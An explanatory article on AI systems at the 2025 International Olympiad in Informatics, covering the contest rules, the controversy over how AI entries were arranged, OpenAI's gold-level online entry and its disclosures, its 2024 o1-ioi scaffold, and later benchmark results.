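# AI results at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics

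## The contest and the terms on which AI companies entered in 2025

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for secondary-school students. Each country may send a team of four, the contestants work alone, and about half of them win a medal. The 2025 contest took place in Sucre, Bolivia, from 27 July to 3 August. As an experiment, the organisers let a few AI companies try their systems on the same problems. One was OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which announced in August that its system had achieved a gold-medal-level score, behind only five of the 330 human contestants. OpenAI had competed in the online track, according to *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), an article on the technology news site The Decoder. Nobody from the IOI supervised the online entries.

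### Format, scoring and medals

The 2025 IOI in Sucre had two contest days, each with three problems and a five-hour limit (IOI, 2025). Each problem was worth 100 points, so a perfect score was 600. For most problems, contestants submitted a C++ program, which an automatic grading system (the judge) ran on test cases that contestants could not see until that day's contest was over. The first day's problems were Souvenirs, Triple Peaks and World Map, and the second day's were Festival, Migrations and Obstacles for a Llama.

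Contestants use a workstation supplied by the organisers, which has no internet access and may connect only to the grading system. Sending even a single ping to another machine can lead to disqualification. Contestants may not bring books, phones or watches. The delegation leaders see the problems the evening before so that they can translate them, and may have no contact with their students from then until the contest ends.

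The organisers split each problem into subtasks, each with its own input limits and share of the 100 points. An easy subtask might limit a list to a few hundred entries, so a slow method is enough. A hard one might allow several hundred thousand, so only a much more efficient algorithm finishes in time. A program's score on a subtask is normally its worst score on any test case in that subtask, so a single wrong answer or timeout can reduce it to zero.

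Across submissions the rule is much kinder. The judge keeps the contestant's best score on each subtask, whichever program earned it, and adds those up. The rules illustrate this with a problem that has two subtasks and a contestant who sends two programs:

| | Subtask 1 | Subtask 2 | Program's own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Second program | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Score that counts | 30 | 40 | 70 |

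Neither program scores more than 40 points alone, but together they give the contestant 70. A contestant can therefore benefit from writing one program for the small inputs and a quite different one for some special case, without ever finding a single method that handles everything.

The submission limit is 50 programs per problem, at most one a minute until the last 15 minutes. After each submission, the judge reports the score on every subtask. If the program falls short on a subtask, the judge also gives the number of one failed test case and the kind of failure, such as a wrong answer or a timeout, but not the test data. The limit is generous for a person, since a student would have to submit a program every two minutes for five hours to use it up on all three of a day's problems. A computer system that can write hundreds of candidate programs in parallel may well have more than it can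 submit, and would then have to choose among them.

Medals depend on rank rather than a fixed score. The IOI regulations set the gold threshold at the highest score that gives gold to at least a twelfth of contestants. At least a quarter must get gold or silver, and at least half must get a medal. With 330 contestants in 2025, the minimums were 28 golds, 83 golds and silvers combined, and 165 medals in total, which meant 28 golds, 55 silvers and 82 bronzes. The IOI statistics page (2025) lists exactly those numbers, so ties at the boundaries added no medals. Gold began at 438.30 points, silver at 338.01 and bronze at 252.00.

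"Gold-medal level" means 438.30 points or more on these six problems. A contestant could lose over a quarter of the available points and still reach it. The AI entries were not included in the ranking of 330, so any rank a company announces comes from comparing its own score with the students' results.

### Some terms for the AI side

The AI systems are built around reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while solving a problem, not counting the computation used to train its models. A company can also use an ensemble, which is a group of models that produce candidate solutions to the same problem. The scaffold is the software around a model that generates, tests and selects its candidate solutions. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so outsiders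 can run it on the IOI problems and check its score.

Test-time compute makes it harder to compare AI systems with students, because a company can use one machine or many thousands in the same five hours that a student gets.

### How the invitations came about

The International Committee, the board that runs the IOI's affairs, discussed inviting companies in the spring. According to the IOI's *Minutes of the 24-28 March 2025 Meetings* (2025), the president, Sun Teck Tan, noted that anyone can look up OpenAI's results for the 2024 contest and suggested inviting other companies to "battle" for a fee. He also noted that human intervention would need some thought. Fredrik Niemelä, a committee member from Sweden, liked the idea and thought it borderline possible for that summer. He thought it could generate media buzz but also risked bad publicity. Niemelä and Eduard Kalinicenko of Latvia agreed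 to draw up a concrete proposal.

The technical committee, which oversees the computers and the grading system, reported that "the only setup which we consider fair" was for companies to bring their hardware to the contest site and have no outside communication. On its advice, the scientific committee, which oversees the problems, was considering only this format. The scientific committee said the organisers would isolate the companies' machines so that they could reach only the contest network, and the machines would submit their programs directly, during the contest and under the same conditions as the students.

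The case for requiring AI systems to run in isolation at the venue seems strong. Judging software can check whether a program is correct, but not who wrote it. If a system runs in a data centre on another continent, an engineer could steer it away from a dead end or pick the best of its candidate programs, with no sign of this in the submission. Isolation at the venue prevents most such help. The drawback is probably that a company can ship only so much hardware to Bolivia, so a system that normally runs across many machines might have to enter in a weaker form.

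When the International Committee met in Sucre shortly before the contest, Tan told the members that some AI companies had received invitations. According to the minutes, which the IOI (2025) later published, the invitations came after March and independently of the committee. They grew out of sponsorship talks that involved Tan, the treasurer Eljakim Schrijvers and Luca Versari of the technical committee. Tan added that nobody had signed any agreement, and that only the company competing on site had a protocol to follow.

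Benjamin Burton, Tan's predecessor as president, warned that AI companies' participation in the International Mathematical Olympiad had brought an "immense backlash". The backlash was over too little transparency, too little notice, and attention drifting away from the students, and Burton's colleagues shared these worries. Burton wanted every volunteer to know about the plan so that anyone with a personal objection could step aside, and hoped that AI would not "chew up the headlines".

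### Sponsorship and fees

OpenAI also helped pay for the event. In the General Assembly, the meeting of all the national delegations, Tan thanked it as one of three new sponsors (IOI, *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025*, 2025). On 30 July, two of its staff, Oleg Mur and Alexander Wei, gave a sponsor talk called "From Competitive Programming to AI Reasoning Models" (IOI, conference agenda, 2025).

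The amounts the AI companies paid are not public. Schrijvers told the International Committee that the companies were contributing "substantial" sums for the competition itself, and that the exact amounts were part of private sponsorship agreements. For a rough sense of scale, Schrijvers put central sponsorship from all sources at about 300,000 euros the following winter, according to the IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026).

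The organisation needed sponsorship money because preparations in Bolivia had gone badly. In March the treasurer was negotiating hotel rooms for 330 people, at a cost of just under 100,000 dollars, to be paid from sponsorship funds. Tan later reminded the committee that IOI 2025 might not have taken place without global sponsors.

Nothing in the minutes suggests that the payments affected the grading, which is automatic. But the way the terms were set was awkward, because the people who negotiated the sponsorship also arranged the entries, and most of the companies competed in a format that the technical committee had not considered fair four months earlier.

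### The terms

The International Committee reviewed a draft of the terms on 28 July and raised no concerns. The draft, included in the IOI's committee minutes, sets up two categories. On-site entrants compete at the venue, where staff can reasonably ensure conditions such as no internet access. Online entrants compete from elsewhere, and their participation is "verified only by the honour system".

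Both kinds of entrant had to clear their announcements with the IOI, which promised not to withhold approval unreasonably. No company could publish before 19:30 Bolivian time on 9 August, one week after the start of the closing ceremony. The delay was meant to keep attention on the students and leave time to agree on the exact wording. Announcements could not mention any other AI company.

The draft also specified what companies could claim. An on-site entrant could state that IOI staff had verified its participation, with "no meaningful human interaction" and the same time and submission limits as the students. An online entrant had to state that its participation was "not verified or supervised in any way with regards to human interaction", but that it had followed the same time and submission limits.

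The second half of that sentence could be better supported than the first. Before the contest, the technical committee had added an interface to the grading system for AI contestants. If the remote companies submitted their programs through it, the IOI's server would have the time and score of each one. The only evidence of what happened before a program reached the server is the company's word. "The same limits" also doesn't cover everything one might want to hold equal, since the draft sets no limit on test-time compute for either category.

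The IOI also asked all entrants to share every human interaction that had taken place, in as much detail as possible, so that it could design better protocols in future. The draft sets no penalty for ignoring this request and does not require companies to make the information public.

The number of companies that took part is unclear. At the International Committee's first meeting in Sucre, Tan spoke of one company on site and two remote ones. Shortly afterwards, on the day before the contest, Tan told the General Assembly that there was one on site and four elsewhere. More companies may have joined in between, but neither set of minutes explains the difference.

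The timing is also unclear. In the earlier account, the two remote companies were to take part "one hour into the start" of each contest day, with no reason given. If they had the full five hours, as the required wording implies, they would have finished an hour after the students. The General Assembly heard only that the on-site company would work at the same time as the contestants, and nothing about a late start.

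### The delegates' reaction

Tan's opening report to the General Assembly mentioned that companies had been invited. A fuller explanation came only on the eve of the first contest day, with an apology for the lack of communication, which Tan called an oversight. This did little to calm the delegates. Mexico asked how much the companies were paying, and Versari could not answer. When Canada asked again later, Niemelä replied that he thought it was not enough. Versari told Greece that the organisers had approached more than six companies. Australia, mindful of what some companies had posted on social media about other competitions, wanted the IOI to enforce its publicity rules strictly. New Zealand argued that a matter with these ramifications should have gone to the whole assembly for a vote. Luxembourg's main concern was transparency, and the IOI's minutes record that delegates returned to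 that subject several times, with anger.

Indonesia called for a straw poll on the next day's plan, and a solid majority indicated that they were "mostly okay" with it. The delegates took the poll on the understanding that it expressed neither happiness with all the details nor support for AI contests in later years. Because the contest was due to start the next morning and the companies had already been invited, the result probably meant little more than a decision not to stop the plan. New Zealand later moved to remove Tan from office, citing the secrecy around the AI competition as one of its reasons, though most of the dispute was about other matters. The motion received 39 votes in favor and 34 against, with 3 abstentions, and failed because it needed two thirds.

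A straw poll from the group discussions later that week is a better guide to opinion, because delegates had time there to talk about the idea itself. They backed an AI competition by 32 to 1, with a very strong push for making it on-site only. They also wanted ethical guidelines, rules on publication, and IOI control of the public messaging. In the same discussions they rejected a paid side contest by 15 to 7 and an IOI for younger children by 20 to 2, so they were not simply approving every proposal. Still, the 33 votes were fewer than half of the 76 cast on the motion against Tan, and the International Committee reported that the discussions were very hard to follow because of the marching bands and the lack of a microphone.

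Some members of the International Committee had a different objection, which on-site checks would not address. They accepted that people would try AI on the IOI problems after the contest, but they objected to having it compete at the same time as the students.

The scientific committee kept its position from March. Its chair, Agustín Santiago Gutiérrez, told the General Assembly that the committee found AI participation interesting and was willing to work towards it, but that it meant extra work for volunteers and should go ahead only if the IOI stood to gain a great deal. The human contest had to run essentially as it always had, and uncontrolled human help and leaked problems had to be ruled out. In its written report after the contest, the committee recommended that the IOI accept only on-site entries as official results in future. Under such a rule, an online entry like OpenAI's would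 not count as official. By February 2026 a working group was looking into an AI contest for that summer, which Tan wanted to run in a "more proper and formal way". The International Committee had not yet agreed to hold one.

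## OpenAI's 2025 entry and what it disclosed

OpenAI announced its result in August 2025, and two of its researchers, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, explained how the system worked. Their short account covers the general design and the outcome but omits most of the numbers an outsider would need to repeat the attempt.

### How the system worked

OpenAI entered an ensemble of reasoning models. Hsu described them as general-purpose and said that OpenAI had not trained any of them specifically for the IOI. The models could run commands in a basic terminal, which would have let them compile a program and try it on small inputs before submitting it. They could not access the internet or search a stored collection of documents.

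In a second stage, another model, with the help of a basic heuristic, selected the best programs to submit, according to The Decoder's summary of Brown's account. The scaffold then sent them to the judge through the interface for AI contestants.

Because of the submission limit, the selection stage can decide the medal. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA tested an open-weight model on the same six problems. Picking at random from their pool of candidates scored 300.10 points, enough for bronze, while a more careful method scored 446.75 from the same pool, enough for gold. OpenAI's selection stage could therefore have added a lot of points even if it was simple.

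Brown said the strongest model in the ensemble was the one behind OpenAI's gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) that July. After the IMO, the company tested that model more widely, found that it also excelled at programming, and used it unmodified at the IOI.

More is public about the mathematics result. The model worked without tools for two sessions of four and a half hours and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medalists graded them and awarded 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). In an interview for that article, Hsu said that towards the end the team had increased the model's thinking time from minutes to hours, with "surprising gains", and that the new capabilities were not in GPT-5, OpenAI's main public model at the time. In a statement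 reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, Alexander Wei, who worked on the project with Hsu and Brown, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and greater test-time compute rather than methods specific to mathematics.

This history makes the "general-purpose" label more believable. OpenAI's team had set out to get a model to write proofs, and a few weeks later the same model was the company's best at a programming contest. But a model that nobody trained specifically for the IOI may still have been trained on many problems from other programming contests, and OpenAI has not said how many. That is hardly unfair, since the students practise on old problems too, but it matters for judging how far the skill would carry over to programming that is nothing like a contest.

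The score is also for the system as a whole. OpenAI has not said how many points the IMO model would have earned alone, or which of the models wrote the programs that counted toward the score.

### The score and the rank

The system scored 533.29 points out of 600. That is almost exactly 95 points above the gold threshold of 438.30. Samadi and colleagues give a breakdown by problem, alongside the scores of the winning student and the student who came 29th and so just missed gold:

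| Problem | OpenAI | Winner | 29th place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souvenirs | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Triple Peaks | 75.29 | 100.00 | 44.83 |
| World Map | 93.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Festival | 100.00 | 100.00 | 82.00 |
| Migrations | 65.00 | 91.23 | 72.89 |
| Obstacles for a Llama | 100.00 | 100.00 | 37.00 |
| Total | 533.29 | 591.23 | 436.72 |

The six figures for OpenAI add up to the announced total. Samadi and colleagues cite the IOI's results page for the whole table but don't explain separately where OpenAI's column comes from.

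The system solved three problems completely and lost 66.71 points on the other three. More than half of the loss came from Migrations, where even the winner did not get full marks. The student in 29th place, a silver medalist with a lower total, beat the system on both Migrations and World Map.

The format of Triple Peaks probably explains the system's slightly odd score on it. The first 70 points were for a program that counts certain triples of mountain peaks. The last 30 were for constructing mountain ranges with as many of these triples as possible, with partial credit based on the number achieved. If the system earned all 70 points in the first part, it earned only 5.29 in the second, which would mean it found the efficient counting method but not a good construction.

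Samadi and colleagues also ranked OpenAI sixth when they compared its score with the official results. Five of the 330 students scored higher, so the system matched or beat 325 of them, or 98.5%. Counting the system as a 331st contestant lowers the figure to 98.2%. Both figures are consistent with the 98th percentile that OpenAI reported.

OpenAI's sixth place was more sensitive to small changes in points than its gold-level result. Samadi and colleagues' system earned 446.75 points, which would have placed 26th, 20 places and about 87 points below OpenAI's system. That averages a little over four points per place, and a single subtask can be worth more. To fall below gold, OpenAI's system would have had to lose nearly the value of a whole problem.

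OpenAI also said that it came first among the AI entrants, which is harder to check. It had between two and four rivals, based on the two counts that the IOI's president gave in Sucre. The companies could not name one another in their announcements, and one that had done badly had little reason to publish its score. The IOI had to approve each announcement, so a false claim to first place would presumably have met an objection. Still, coming first in a field of three to five, with the other scores missing, is much less informative than the comparison with 330 students.

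### What OpenAI left out

Samadi and colleagues noted in October 2025 that OpenAI had disclosed neither its compute budget nor its method. OpenAI did not say how many candidate programs the system wrote for each problem, how much hardware it ran on, or how long the models spent on each attempt. It did not identify the models, apart from linking the strongest one to the IMO, or explain the rule that helped choose the submissions.

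It is also unclear how the system used the judge's replies to its submissions. A student who sees that a program has timed out on the largest inputs will look for a faster algorithm. OpenAI's system may have done something similar, or it may only have used the replies to decide which of its finished programs to submit next, which requires much less understanding of what went wrong.

Nor has OpenAI published any log of human interaction during the run. The organisers, who had asked for such details, may have one.

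OpenAI disclosed far more about its attempt on the 2024 problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the system generated 10,000 candidate solutions for each subtask and explains how it grouped and ranked them. One plausible reason OpenAI disclosed less about its 2025 entry is that the strongest model in 2025 was experimental and unreleased. That would explain why OpenAI withheld details about the model, but not really why it left out the number of samples or what people did during the contest.

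The closest thing to a later disclosure concerns a different competition, the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which OpenAI entered in September 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) explains that in this university contest, teams of three share one computer for five hours, and a program earns credit only if it passes every hidden test. OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems. The company was more specific this time about which model solved what, reporting that GPT-5 solved 11 and an experimental reasoning model solved the last and hardest.

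Willison (2025) wanted to know whether the models at the ICPC had been able to run the code they wrote, since the IMO results had come without tools. Ahmed El-Kishky of OpenAI later confirmed that the models had a code execution environment but no internet access. This resembles Hsu's description of the IOI set-up, but OpenAI has not said that the two ensembles were much the same.

### How far the conditions matched those of the students

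OpenAI said that its system had worked under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants, and acknowledged that the organisers had not directly supervised the run. Both statements follow the wording that the IOI required of online entrants. Claiming the same limits is narrower than claiming the same conditions overall, though the two are easy to confuse.

| Condition | Students | OpenAI's system | Evidence for OpenAI's side |
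|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Five hours a day | Five hours a day | The judge's timestamps |
| Submissions | 50 per problem | 50 per problem | The judge's count |
| Internet | Blocked by the organisers | None, according to Hsu | OpenAI's word |
| Human help | Staff in the hall to prevent it | No supervision by the IOI | OpenAI's word |
| Computation | One workstation | Undisclosed | Nothing public |

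The score and the first two rows are the well-supported claims, because the programs went through the IOI's judge and OpenAI did not have to find its own graders. A small gap remains because an arrival time shows that a program came in before the deadline, but not when the system first saw the problem. To establish that, the IOI would also need a record of when it gave OpenAI the problem statements.

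If OpenAI had its full five hours after the late start mentioned in the IOI's committee minutes, the students were free to discuss the problems during OpenAI's last hour. An engineer with a web browser might have been able to use those discussions, though a system with no internet access could not. The organisers warned that they might delay posting the problems and test data, because some countries that could not reach Bolivia were considering taking part unofficially online. A delay would have limited what anyone could find, but it would not have stopped people from discussing solutions. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI took advantage of this hour.

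"No internet" also meant something different for OpenAI than for the students. OpenAI's system was remote, so it needed an outside connection to submit its programs, while the students' machines did not. Hsu's statement must therefore be about what the models could access, and outsiders could not inspect how OpenAI enforced that limit.

The largest difference is probably computation, and Samadi and colleagues measured how much extra attempts can raise a score. With 50 candidates per subtask, their system scored 332.27 points, just short of silver. With 5,000, it scored 446.75 and reached gold, using the same model and submission limit. The larger run took roughly 14.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), half of them for ranking the candidates. OpenAI may have used more than this or far less, and without a figure nobody can say how much of its score came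 from better models and how much from more attempts.

### Whether the comparison with students is fair

A sceptic would reject the rank for this reason alone. Sixth place among students suggests a contest between similar competitors, and a student with a thousand copies of themselves would also have scored higher. The best reply is that extra attempts help only if the model has a reasonable chance of finding the right algorithm. Samadi and colleagues gave four open-weight models up to 5,000 attempts per subtask, with no submission limit, and only one of them could have reached gold. The hidden tests are also no easier for a program selected from many attempts.

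Both points seem right, and which one matters more depends on the question. If the question is whether an AI system can solve these problems in five hours, the amount of hardware is mostly a matter of cost. But we can learn almost nothing from the rank about whether the system reasons as efficiently as a gifted teenager.

The other serious doubt is about human help. Tan had told the IOI's General Assembly that the extent of human intervention in the remote entries "could not be guaranteed". Even a single hint to drop a hopeless approach might be worth 20 points.

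However, the score is believable without any such help. According to Brown, software chose the submissions, and the result fits with later ones. Samadi and colleagues reached gold with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released. If that model can pass the gold threshold with a published method, it is not surprising that the company's best unreleased model, working alongside others, scored 87 points more. GPT-5's 11 solved problems at the ICPC also make the score more believable, although Samadi and colleagues complain that the AI companies disclosed few details about that contest too. This evidence cannot rule out a hint that gained the system a few places, but it makes it unlikely that the gold-level score depended on one.

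The Decoder called the result a significant leap forward. The best argument for that view is that the problems were new and the IOI's judge did the marking. The students first saw each day's problems that morning, so OpenAI's models could not have memorised the solutions. A company that tests its own model on last year's contest can offer neither assurance. The main weakness is that this was a single run on six problems. The system lost 67 points across three of them, nearly 60 on Triple Peaks and Migrations, and a different selection of problems could easily have moved the total by that much in either direction.

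Remote entries can be more tightly controlled than OpenAI's IOI entry was. Google DeepMind also competed remotely at the ICPC that September, but said its system worked "under the guidance of the competition organizers". The system started ten minutes after the human teams, and Google DeepMind published its solutions, so other programmers could at least read the system's code.

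## OpenAI's 2024 attempt and how the two years compare

OpenAI also entered the 2024 IOI, held that September in Alexandria, Egypt. Its system, o1-ioi, scored 213 points out of 600, about four points short of a bronze medal. OpenAI announced the result four days after the contest ended, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced its first reasoning model, o1. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, published in February 2025, gives a fuller account and describes a system that depended far more on human engineering than the 2025 entry apparently did.

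### How o1-ioi worked

OpenAI trained o1 further with reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems, which improved its C++ and taught it to run and repair its own programs. OpenAI then built a scaffold that handled each problem one subtask at a time.

For each subtask, the scaffold gave the model the problem statement with the other subtasks removed, and the model wrote 10,000 programs. This suited the IOI's subtask scoring, but it produced tens of thousands of candidates for a typical problem, and the system could submit only 50 of them.

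To narrow down the candidate programs, the model wrote small programs that generate random test inputs and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. The scaffold kept inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accepted, until it had 256 per subtask. It then ran the candidates on these inputs and put those with identical outputs on all of them in the same cluster. This step doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. If two programs in a cluster are wrong, they are probably wrong in the same way, so submitting both would waste an attempt.

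The system then scored each candidate for ranking, combining a learned estimate of its quality with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public test cases. A cluster's score was the average of its members' scores, minus a penalty for each submission the system had already made from it. OpenAI tuned the weights by simulating the whole submission process on IOI problems from earlier years.

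The scaffold cycled through the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and submitted the top candidate from the top cluster each time. Once a program earned full marks on a subtask, the scaffold used it to check candidates for other subtasks. For example, if one subtask allows lists of up to 300 numbers and a harder one allows up to 300,000, a correct program for the harder subtask must also be right on the short lists. The scaffold could therefore reject any candidate that disagreed on those lists with the program that had already earned full marks. The judge's replies thus influenced which finished program the scaffold sent next, but in OpenAI's description, the model did not rewrite programs in response to them.

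### What the selection was worth

Submitting 50 candidates at random would have scored 156 points on average, according to OpenAI, so the selection method added 57 points. OpenAI also tried a version without selection that could make 10,000 submissions per problem. It scored 362.14, just above the 2024 gold threshold of 359.71.

A contestant would not recognise this as a gold-level result. The 2025 rules allow one submission a minute, and at that rate 10,000 submissions would take almost a week for a single problem. With that many attempts, the judge selects the best programs instead of the scaffold. The figure does show that the model could write programs worth a gold medal, but that the scaffold mostly could not find them. If the pool of candidates was the same in each case, there were 206 points to gain over random choice, and the scaffold gained a little over a quarter of them.

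The size of the pool is uncertain because *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes it in two ways. It gives 10,000 samples per subtask in the section on the scaffold and in the later comparison with o3, a newer model, but 10,000 per problem in the section on the live contest. For a problem with five subtasks, sampling per subtask would take five times as much computation.

Problems that were hard for students were not always hard for the model. The programs that scored 362.14 points earned all 100 points on Nile. They earned 44 on Hieroglyphs, where the average student got fewer than 5, but only 37 on Mosaic, where the average student got 59.

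Hugging Face's *Open R1*, a report from the company's project on open reasoning models, gives results for more than 40 models on the 2024 problems. The team generated 50 programs per subtask and used a selection method similar to OpenAI's to stay within the contest limit. No model reached a medal, but o1 came very close to bronze. o1-ioi had finished at about the same level with extra training and up to 200 times as many samples. The comparison is loose because the public version of o1 may have been later than the one OpenAI had started from. Still, it suggests that the extra training and samples improved o1-ioi's result only modestly under the 50-submission limit.

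### o3 on the same problems

After the contest, OpenAI ran o3 on the same six problems. It scored 395.64 points, 36 above the gold threshold, with 50 submissions per problem.

The method for o3 was much simpler. The model received the whole problem statement and wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and the scaffold submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. It didn't prompt the model separately for each subtask or cluster the programs. OpenAI attributes the improvement partly to strategies that o3 learned in training. For example, o3 often wrote a slow program that was easy to get right, then checked its fast program against it on small inputs. Engineers had built a cruder form of this checking into o1-ioi's scaffold by hand.

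The o3 result is weaker evidence than a contest entry because the problems were already public. OpenAI states that the contest took place after the model's training cut-off and that a search found none of the problems in the training data. This addresses the concern that o3 had trained on the problems, but it relies on OpenAI's word. A company testing on old problems can also try several versions of a model and several selection rules, then publish the best result. OpenAI does not explain why it chose to submit the programs with the longest thinking, or say whether it tried anything else. For this test, it used a later version of o3, with more recent training data, than in its other programming-contest tests.

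| | o1-ioi | o3 | 2025 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 2024, live | 2024, after the contest | 2025, live |
| Score | 213 | 395.64 | 533.29 |
| Gold threshold | 359.71 | 359.71 | 438.30 |
| Students with a lower score | 49%, according to OpenAI | At least 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Programs written | 10,000 per subtask or per problem | 1,024 per problem | Undisclosed |
| Selection | Clustering, ranking and a submission schedule | The 50 with the most test-time compute | Another model and a basic heuristic |

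OpenAI gave no percentile for o3. The figure in the table is a minimum based on the medal count. Only 34 of the 362 students reached the gold threshold, so the other 328 must have scored less than o3.

### From the 49th to the 98th percentile

OpenAI's headline comparison is between the two live entries, and it uses percentiles. That is the right choice, because the raw scores come from different problems. The International Olympiad in Informatics' *Tasks* list gives the average score on each problem, and adding these up shows that the 2025 set was easier. The IOI's medal thresholds moved too:

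| | 2024 | 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of average scores | 220.84 | 251.90 | 31.06 |
| Bronze threshold | 216.97 | 252.00 | 35.03 |
| Silver threshold | 289.31 | 338.01 | 48.70 |
| Gold threshold | 359.71 | 438.30 | 78.59 |

The jump from 213 to 533 points therefore overstates the progress. Subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct for this, because the medal thresholds rose by 35 points at bronze but 79 at gold. o3's 395.64 points would have been a silver-medal score in 2025.

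A percentile avoids this by comparing each system with students who faced the same problems, since their scores also fall when the problems are harder. A system in the middle of the field can miss a medal because the bronze threshold always falls near there, as the rules give medals to at least half of the contestants. In 2024 the IOI gave medals to 189 of the 362 students (52%), which put the threshold at about the 48th percentile.

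A score of 213 points is below the bronze threshold, so at most 173 students (47.8%) can have scored less, whereas the 49th percentile, taken literally, would have earned a bronze. OpenAI may have counted the field differently, for example by leaving out the nine students who competed off site that year. If all nine won medals, that would give 173 of 353, or 49.0%. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison with 2025.

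Chance matters more because the scores were close together. In 2024, 93 bronze medallists scored within the 72 points between the bronze and silver thresholds, about 1.3 students per point. If scores were as closely spaced just below bronze, a single 20-point subtask would have moved o1-ioi by around 26 places, or 7 percentile points. One run can therefore show only that o1-ioi placed around the middle of the field.

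The field was also smaller in 2025, with 330 students from 84 countries, compared with 362 from 91 IOI members in 2024. If many of the missing students were strong, the 98th percentile would have been easier to reach. But even if 32 more students had competed in 2025, matching the 2024 total, and all of them had beaten OpenAI's system, the system would still have finished ahead of 325 of the 362, or 89.8%. The smaller field can therefore explain only a fraction of the rise.

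A percentile doesn't correct for the mix of problems, however. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, raised this issue about the mathematics olympiad in *We didn't learn much from the IMO*. The IMO normally has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one, which made the set less informative about what AI systems could do. The IOI's mix also varies. In 2024, students averaged 4.60 points on Hieroglyphs and 17.57 on Tree, while the lowest average in 2025 was 31.84, on Festival. Ranking a system against students would correct for this if it struggled with the same problems they did. o1-ioi's results on Hieroglyphs and Mosaic suggest that it didn't, so a different mix could have raised or lowered its percentile without any change in ability.

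None of this seems large enough to explain a move from the middle of the field to sixth place. The rise is real, at least as a description of the two entries. But if we accept the o3 result, OpenAI had a system at the 90th percentile or higher by February 2025, so most of the rise in percentile terms came in the first few months rather than evenly over the year. The later improvement may still have been large, because moving from 30th place to sixth adds only about 7 percentile points in a field of this size.

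### How much of the gain came from the models

The comparison between o1-ioi and o3 is the best evidence that the models themselves improved, because both had the same problems and submission limit. o3 scored 183 points more with a simpler scaffold and at most about a tenth as many programs, so neither better selection nor more attempts can explain the gain. Computation could still explain part of it, because OpenAI did not publish how much each model used per program, and o3 may have used much more. Training o3 also took far more computation than training o1.

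*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* has a more detailed breakdown for Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests and rates its users much as chess players are rated. A lead of 400 points means that the stronger competitor should finish ahead about ten times in eleven. OpenAI estimated these ratings by simulating contests:

| System | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
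| o1-ioi, no scaffold | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full scaffold | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

The special training added 134 points and the scaffold added 407, mostly from the simple filter. o3 gained another 510 over the complete system, but its rating also depended on help from outside the model. OpenAI had dropped the hand-written rules, but it still generated many candidate programs per problem (the appendix indicates 1,162 attempts) and used a learned scoring function to rank and choose among them.

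OpenAI has published no such breakdown for the 2025 system, though a few extra runs on the same six problems, such as o3 with its old method, would provide one. It would matter because test-time methods can add many points. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* reports that one of NVIDIA's models averaged 304 points on the 2025 problems with a single attempt and 502 after five rounds of submitting programs and revising them based on their scores. The model was the same throughout, so test-time methods accounted for all 198 extra points, twice the margin by which OpenAI's system beat the gold threshold.

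So improvements in the model probably explain most of the rise between o1-ioi and o3. The published evidence doesn't show whether the difference between o3's result and the 2025 system's came from a better model, an ensemble or a bigger computing budget. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's Noam Brown described the 2025 scaffold as far simpler than the 2024 one, and suggested that within another year the model itself could outperform any scaffold the team might devise. Weeks later, at the ICPC in September 2025, OpenAI's system chose its own submissions with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever", according to a statement by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad that Willison reproduced. Its first submission was correct on 11 of the 12 problems, and it solved the other on its ninth try.

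## What other models scored on the 2025 problems and at IOI 2026

In August 2025, publicly available models were far weaker than OpenAI's unreleased system, according to an outside test reported that month. By October 2026, two public models had perfect scores on three years of IOI problems, and an NVIDIA system had outscored every student at the 2026 contest.

### Outside tests of public models

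*LiveOIBench* (2025) tested 34 models, covering those publicly available in the autumn of 2025, on 403 problems from 72 official informatics olympiads held in different regions between 2023 and 2025. GPT-5 placed at about the 82nd percentile of human contestants. The paper found minimal evidence of contamination, which occurs when test problems appear in a model's training data. OpenAI reported a much higher result for its IOI entry, the 98th percentile, against students who were probably a stronger field than those at most regional contests.

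*IOI* (2026) is a benchmark from Vals AI, a company that tests language models. Each model works in an isolated environment with a C++ compiler and the files a student would get. It can write and run its own tests but has no internet access. The benchmark software then runs the model's final program on the official test data and scores each subtask.

This is stricter than the contest in one respect, because the model is judged on one program per problem and gets no feedback on its score, while a student can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

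As of 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both averaged 100% over three years of problems. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 96.89% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 95.06%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged 81.89%. The three years are probably 2024 to 2026. If so, two public models can now earn all 600 points on the 2025 problems, on which OpenAI's 2025 system earned 533.29.

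Vals AI lists 24 minutes, $5.31 and 8.22 million tokens per test for Gemini 4 Argon. Even if a test covers only one problem, all six problems of one year would take about 49 million tokens. The gold-level run by Samadi and colleagues in 2025 used roughly 300 times as many.

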